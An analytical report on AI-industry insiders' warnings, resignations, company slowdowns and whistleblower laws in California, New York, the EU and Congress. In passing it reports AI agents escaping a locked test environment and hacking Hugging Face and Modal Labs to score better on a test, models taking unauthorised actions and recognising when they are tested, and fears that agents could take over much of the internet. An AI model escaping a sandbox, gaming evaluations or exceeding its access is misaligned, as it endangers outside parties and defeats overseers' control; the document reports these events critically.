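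The pioneers have mixed records as forecasters. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and he has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. But he was right about neural networks through decades when most of his colleagues were not. In a 2015 paper, Russell and his colleagues gave an older example of a mistaken forecast. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They used the story to argue against ruling out powerful AI, but it is also evidence that a field's leading figure can be a poor judge of its future.

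Bengio's confession of motivated reasoning similarly makes him more credible, because it shows he is willing to admit error, but it also means that one of the best-informed people in the field misjudged the danger for years. If he is right now, LeCun may be making the same mistake. Outsiders can't use Bengio's expertise to tell which of them is mistaken, because he also had that expertise when he misjudged the danger.

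The pioneers' warnings are still good evidence that the danger is not a fantasy of people who misunderstand the technology, which was a common reply to such fears before 2023. They are much weaker evidence for any particular probability or date.

### What Hinton and Bengio did in 2026

On 16 September 2026, the day of LawZero's funding announcement, Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed something like the controls on nuclear arms (AFP, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). A week later he addressed the UN Security Council in a debate that France had convened. He had briefed the Council by video in 2025, when he said that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years (United Nations, *10005th Meeting (PM)*). This time he called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training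 it and again before deploying it. He also said they should need a licence and liability insurance, as in other dangerous industries, and should report incidents under a shared definition.

Amodei and Altman told the same meeting that the world could lose control of AI, and both asked governments for safeguards. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, replied that governments could not ignore them "because they are right", and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new structure of global governance. The United States holds a veto, so the Council can do little without its support. The obstacle was American opposition rather than Bengio's standing, since even the companies that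 his proposals would bind were asking for some form of control.

Two weeks later, in his October letter, Bengio asked employees of the companies who put safety first to leave. He granted that they had more information and resources inside the companies, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. In Hirschman's terms, he was recommending exit over voice. He also wrote that laboratories like his own needed people, so he has an interest in the advice. If many researchers follow it, later resignations will be harder to interpret, because some will be responses to Bengio's appeal and not to anything the researchers saw at work.

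In an interview that autumn, Hinton told the Guardian that within a year AI could cause a large accident, such as a temporary failure of the financial system or the electricity grid (Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*). He added that he was not a catastrophist, but that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. His accident forecast is easier to test than his figure for extinction, because anyone will be able to check it by late 2027. He also told Channel 4 News that he was pleased to see Anthropic warn about its own technology (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

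On 13 November the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. The organisers had invited two outside speakers, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. Hinton was to speak about safety, cybersecurity, employment and AI's wider effect on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). But competitiveness led the agenda, as Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The leaders' most prominent AI project, a plan for seven "gigafactories" (huge data centres for training and running models), had stalled in a dispute over the EU's budget.

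## Resignations from AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 over the company's handling of safety, two years before Hinton left Google to warn about AI. In 2021 he founded another AI company, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI for the same reason. He had co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT, so OpenAI lost some of the people who had done most to advance its work.

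### An exit that created a competitor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out the founders' case for competing with their old employer. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that many companies are able to build it. A careful company that also succeeds commercially can pull its rivals towards better practice, which he calls a race to the top. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

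Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the trade is a bad one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by racing for the lead, Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason for it to be first. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead companies that hear the praise.

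The main question is what OpenAI, Google and other companies would have done without Anthropic. The evidence from the early years favours the founders, because Anthropic did not start the commercial rush. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Anthropic's part in the rush since then is harder to defend. Amodei himself describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and in a race that close, each company gives the others a reason to hurry. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, one of the two Anthropic team leaders who backed Coxon, wrote that developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Another strong competitor adds to that fear at every other company, however careful its own staff are. Anthropic has also backed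 away from its promises under pressure. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, in February 2026 it abandoned a commitment that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the abilities of its models.

People who left OpenAI in protest after 2021 could join Anthropic and keep doing similar work, and several did. This made resigning easier, but it also meant that a protest against one frontier company often strengthened another.

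### The agreements that kept people quiet

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that was trying to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI disbanded the team, and by the end of the month Leike was working for Anthropic.

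Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a few weeks earlier and refused to sign its exit agreement, although he stood to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

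On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week OpenAI had removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

OpenAI's decision to drop its non-disparagement terms for departing employees is the change in this history most easily attributed to insiders. The terms had been in force for years, and the company dropped them within days of their becoming public, with no accident or election in between. It helped that journalists had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute their contents, and that the company lost almost nothing by dropping the clause. Leike's complaint about the allocation of computing power got no such result. The contrast fits the prediction that companies give way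 on what they can easily give up.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. As the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* described it, the group wanted protection from retaliation because broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. They asked companies to make four commitments:

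1. Drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from punishing employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first demand, and it responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth demand would require far more of a company, because an employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed. But it also addresses a real problem, because most of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal, so ordinary whistleblower laws would not have covered them.

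Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. Its long and detailed scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a year after he resigned, drew almost a million visitors in its first weeks, according to the group's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), an article on the group's next proposal, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo was far less famous than Hinton, and his resignation had made much less of an impression than the scenario did.

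### February to July 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. He warned of a series of connected crises, not only AI. The American Bazaar quotes him on how hard he found it at Anthropic "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no example of the company failing to do so. The letter contained little that a legislator or manager could have acted on. He planned to move back to Britain, write, and study poetry.

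On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the industry might have to slow down to let society adapt.

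A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

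SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Leike. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company from the first evening, which uses staff numbers taken from the networking site LinkedIn:

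| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Readers need these shares to correct for the selection problem, but they are rough. LinkedIn includes sales and office staff, and people kept signing after that evening. The differences between the companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and its employees were signing alongside their chief executive, Amodei. Nobody of his rank signed at Google, so signing there probably took more nerve. According to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. That share is surprisingly high, given that OpenAI and Anthropic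 both endorsed the statement within a day.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence, complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thought the wording had to be vague to attract so many signatures, and he was probably right, since a signatory could fear extinction or merely want better security testing.

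The companies did slow down for a while that summer. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic revealed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions, in one case during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team could return only after meeting set criteria (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The companies were reacting to their own accidents, and Coxon's resignation did not cause the slowdown because he resigned after it.

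### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he joined because he thought it was more cautious. On Tuesday 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to get there first. He did not call the safety work at either company fake but, according to The Next Web, thought it was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision by themselves.

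He told Axios that Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes looked to him like "excessive paranoia", which helped to justify pressing ahead. He also said that models now regularly recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes tests less reliable.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend), agreed that staff really believed AI could kill everybody. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

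Marks's remark deserves the most weight because it concerns the whole staff rather than one person, as a resignation does. But it is still one man's impression, and the head of a safety team probably hears more from worried colleagues than from relaxed ones. Hubinger's figure was less unusual than it seemed. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI. It was new, however, for someone responsible for preventing such a disaster to give a figure like that publicly, under his own name, and keep his job.

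### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of that kind could take over much of the internet.

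He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did.

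Amodei defended having ignored earlier calls for a pause, such as the one Bengio and Russell signed in 2023. He said the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory work, but he leaves out what governments could have done with three more years, even though he writes that society needs time to deliberate.

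Coxon's post may have hurried Amodei's essay or sharpened its tone, but only Anthropic's internal drafts could show whether it did more. Neither of Amodei's reasons depends on Coxon, and Amodei had already signed the July statement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development.

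Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). David Karpf, a political communication scholar, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also attacked the comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside the banks. Those supervisors are effective because the state can punish the bank, while evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised, but Karpf's objection applies until a law requires them.

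### October and November

David Robinson's complaint against OpenAI, published in The Atlantic at the start of October, was narrower than Coxon's. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, which becomes more dangerous as the technology grows more capable, and cited its failure to stop its models from going rogue in tests. He praised his former colleagues but thought they were sprinting from one launch to the next when the work called for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (reposted in LampLighter, 2026, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He added that AI companies did not know how to build in layers of protection like those of a nuclear plant, but that other people did. A regulator could work with this remedy by consulting nuclear inspectors.

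On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay, and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

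Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. The AI Futures Project estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Eli Lifland thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January, so the postponed AI model should start with better ones.

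| Measure | Estimated delay until AI can do AI research by itself | Estimated delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The two judgements are compatible, because Amodei was describing the cost to Anthropic and Lifland the benefit to everybody else. But the delay is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland's group also has a position to defend, as it wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an agreement with China. Its estimates come from its own model and have wide uncertainty. Another forecaster might find a somewhat longer delay, but only a very different model would estimate months rather than days.

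The claim that no incident caused the delay leaves open other causes, including criticism. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing attacks on the company from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Insiders' warnings were part of those attacks and may have contributed to the delay, but nobody has produced a document or a date that links them to the decision. It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic, which announced it eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose on the news. If investors approved, the delay is weaker evidence of the company's sincerity than six weeks of lost time would suggest.

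OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This makes the limits numerical, but a model can predict text no better than its predecessor and still be far more capable, for instance because its makers have trained it further on difficult tasks. No company had accepted a limit by early December.

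### Three resignations and their audiences

View counts for Leike's, Sharma's and Coxon's posts differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The comparison comes from Lichtenberg's article in Fortune. According to a note on the article, Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and an editor checked the result, so each figure needs a second source.

Coxon's view count is well supported. Axios reported more than 115 million views on 9 September, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported more than 150 million a day later. The American Bazaar supports Sharma's count, putting it at over a million, though the article gets his surname wrong. Lichtenberg is the only source for Leike's 6.1 million views.

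| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Safety work had lost out to products at OpenAI | The world faces many connected crises | AI's builders think it could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | Over 150 million |
| Period | Not stated | 48 hours | Two days |
| Other source for the count | None | The American Bazaar | Axios, Forlini |

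Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many views. X may also have changed how it promotes posts since 2024. These factors could not explain so large a gap, and the order of magnitude is probably right.

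The shares Coxon gave up can explain little of the gap in attention. He told Axios about them on the Wednesday, when his post already had over 115 million views, so most of that audience cannot have been reacting to his sacrifice. Kokotajlo also put far more of his wealth at risk in 2024 and received far less attention. Giving up the shares may have helped Coxon later with journalists and legislators who wanted to know whether he was sincere.

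His colleagues' support is a better candidate for what was new about this resignation. Hubinger and Marks replied while the post was still spreading, and some readers thought their replies were the bigger news. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who is sceptical of such claims, called the responses more shocking than the resignation. But agreement alone was not new. Altman had answered Leike in 2024 by conceding that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Hubinger's reply differed because it included a probability and the words "kill all humans".

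Unlike either predecessor, Coxon had the summer's incidents to draw on. Forlini thinks the attack on Hugging Face showed the public what an AI going rogue looks like, which is consistent with the result of Engagious's dial tests using the same episode. But the incidents cannot fully explain the sensation Coxon caused. The July statement, which was written so that a thousand people could sign it, came a week after the attack and had far more eminent names on it, yet caused less of a sensation.

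Lichtenberg's explanation, hostility to data centres, is harder to check. People mostly object to data centres because of electricity bills, and nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post had been fighting data centre projects. The public was equally hostile in October, when Robinson's magazine essay seems to have attracted much less attention, although magazine essays spread differently from posts on X.

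The remaining explanation is an availability cascade, which is compatible with all of the above. Coxon began a round of interviews on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. If a cascade mostly explains why the message succeeded, it would be a mistake to look for the cause in the message itself.

Three posts are too few for any analysis to separate at least five explanations. Lichtenberg's premise that Leike's message was nearly identical to Coxon's also needs correcting. Leike complained mainly about his employer's priorities, while Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might kill them. Coxon's message was blunter and would have spread further in any year.

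### The case against Coxon

Coxon's critics first object that he was a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months. That is a fair objection to his forecasts but a weak one to his report of what colleagues believe, because he didn't need seniority to know their views and more senior people confirmed his report.

A more serious complaint is that Coxon gave no particulars. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing non-public about either company's practices. Forlini, who quotes both, adds that he named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and mainly asked other researchers to demand different conditions. She replies that a post with little detail may make it easier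 for the next person to speak without feeling obliged to prove everything. Her argument has some merit, and a confidentiality agreement might have kept him from saying more. But OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024 because reporters had the documents, and Coxon identified no practice that a company could be made to stop.

The most popular charge against such warnings is that they are advertising for AI companies, but in Coxon's case it is also the least convincing. He left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares. He still held OpenAI shares, which qualifies his remark that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he was accusing OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wanted would hurt it.

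Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days, but the prediction put off some people in Washington. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still favoured a select committee on AI, because then the lawmaker's own staff would not have to learn the subject.

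## What the legislative record shows

California had tried twice to regulate frontier AI before Coxon resigned, and insider critics took part in both attempts. Drafts of both bills survive, so readers can see what changed from one version to the next and sometimes who asked for the change.

### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have forbidden them to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it would also have protected almost everyone who worked on AI, including contractors, if they reported a serious risk before any harm occurred.

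Hinton, Bengio and Russell all backed California's SB 1047. When OpenAI opposed the bill, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, responded publicly that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. One newspaper counted 165 opponents on the industry's side. Some eminent researchers also objected, including LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. The bill passed both houses, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

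In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The insiders may therefore have convinced him of the danger but not of the bill's approach to it. Industry pressure could also explain the veto, and a governor would be unlikely to cite it in his message.

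The insiders with the clearest influence on the bill's text weakened it. In July 2024 Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, asked legislators to drop the attorney general's power to sue a developer for poor safety practices before any disaster. Legislators largely did so in August, and Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

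### The expert panel and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li how California should regulate frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they valued insiders for "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability". According to the Public Press, they advised protecting employees, contractors and third parties who report any safety risk.

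In this advice, the panel accepts the complaint in the 2024 Right to Warn letter that ordinary whistleblower laws don't cover dangers that are legal. The letter plausibly influenced the panel, since it came first and was the best-known statement of the problem. But this remains a presumption, because lawyers had long known about the gap, and federal protections in aviation and on the railways already covered safety hazards that broke no rule. Since Li had opposed SB 1047, the theory of biased advice suggests that the panel's support for whistleblowers should have counted for more than Wiener's.

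Wiener presented his next bill, SB 53, as a way to carry out the panel's advice. The Senate passed an early version 37–0. In early September 2025, legislators rewrote dozens of lines, and Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September.

| | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report with protection | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
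| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Full duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed these cuts as changes made "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about their trade secrets and about employees drawing them into public disputes. Which company asked for which cut is still unknown. Wiener said he could not recall, his office declined to answer, and the Senate withheld its correspondence with him. Anthropic gave what Wiener's spokesman called technical assistance and endorsed the bill, but nobody has shown that it asked for the narrower definition of a whistleblower.

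David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, had predicted something like this a year earlier. On 17 September 2024 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. He said lobbyists in California arrived at the last moment to turn each "shall" into a "may". The September amendments still went ahead, though California's legislators may never have heard his warning.

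### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 creates a special protection for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

1. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
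2. The company has broken the duties that SB 53 imposes, such as publishing a safety framework.

Companies above the $500 million threshold must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, does not support the Public Press's claim that warnings given before any harm are unprotected. A danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" has, by definition, not yet come about, and an employee needs only reasonable grounds for believing in it. The newspaper seems to have taken the harm requirement from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual injury, death or other harm, but that list mainly determines who counts as a covered employee.

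An older California law also partly offsets the restriction to safety staff by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an accountant who learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework could probably report it safely, but she would not be protected for reporting that a test had found something alarming. The exclusion of contractors matters more, since they often outnumber employees in AI. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not help a safety engineer who feared how the armed forces might use a model.

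SB 53 offers little to whistleblowers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The penalty for violating whistleblower protections is $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

Nobody outside the attorney general's office can yet tell whether employees used the new provisions in 2026. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The law may not have protected the year's best-known critics. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he was probably not a covered employee, and he posted his warning on X, which the law does not cover. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October may well have held covered jobs, but SB 53 would help them only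 if OpenAI had dismissed them for warning managers or officials of a qualifying danger.

### New York, the European Union and the federal bill

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to produce safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the act into line with California's SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with wording close to SB 53's. The sponsors resisted and kept stronger liability rules in the version she signed in December. New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers.

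A 2019 European Union (EU) directive on whistleblowers covers breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches anonymously in any EU language. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public. Of the four systems, the EU's comes closest to meeting the fourth demand in the Right to Warn letter. But European law may not protect the job of an employee in San Francisco who uses the channel.

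| | Who has protection | For reporting | To whom | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety staff | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State or federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, labour law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Managers or public bodies | In force; the RAISE Act is due to start in January 2027 |
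| EU, 2019 directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities; the press in some cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; the 2026 version adds contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security | Managers or government | A bill; awaiting a vote in August 2026 |

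Insider critics of AI cannot have caused the New York and EU protections, because New York last strengthened its labour law in 2021 and the EU directive is older. In New York, the critics' allies mostly prevented a loss of existing protections.

The federal bill has the best-documented link to insiders. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's confidentiality agreements and sent their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long record on whistleblowers. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements in August and introduced the bill in May 2025. He was likely to sponsor a whistleblower bill for some industry, but the complaint gave him a reason to write one for AI. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

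The bill would protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and its threshold for protection is lower than that of California's SB 53. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the difference with the summer's attack on Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen the attack and told a government body might have had no protection under existing law. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would also have had to believe that the attack could cause a catastrophe. They note that Congress usually passes such laws after a disaster, as it did after Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. Kingdon's theory would have some trouble explaining the Grassley text's adoption without a disaster, although the summer's incidents might count as a small one.

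### Washington after 8 September

Congress already had AI bills before it when Coxon posted. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a LawAI commentary, Trahan wrote that she had joined because of the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The pair's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. The same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require that developers be able to shut down their most powerful systems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked the shutdown bill to the attack, but members of Congress seldom draft a bill in two days, so the attack probably affected its timing and reception more than its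 contents.

The Senate bill that drew attention after Coxon's post was also a revival. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and allow the government to block unsafe models. Reuters' sources were a Senate aide and a lobbyist.

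Some early press accounts named sponsors for the bill, but it had none. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating it and had released neither text nor details. Their aides said it built on a bill the two had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon's warning may have spurred the talks, but it was not the source of the plan.

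By 29 September the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had not agreed and that his committee could not take up the bill before the election. There were several obstacles:

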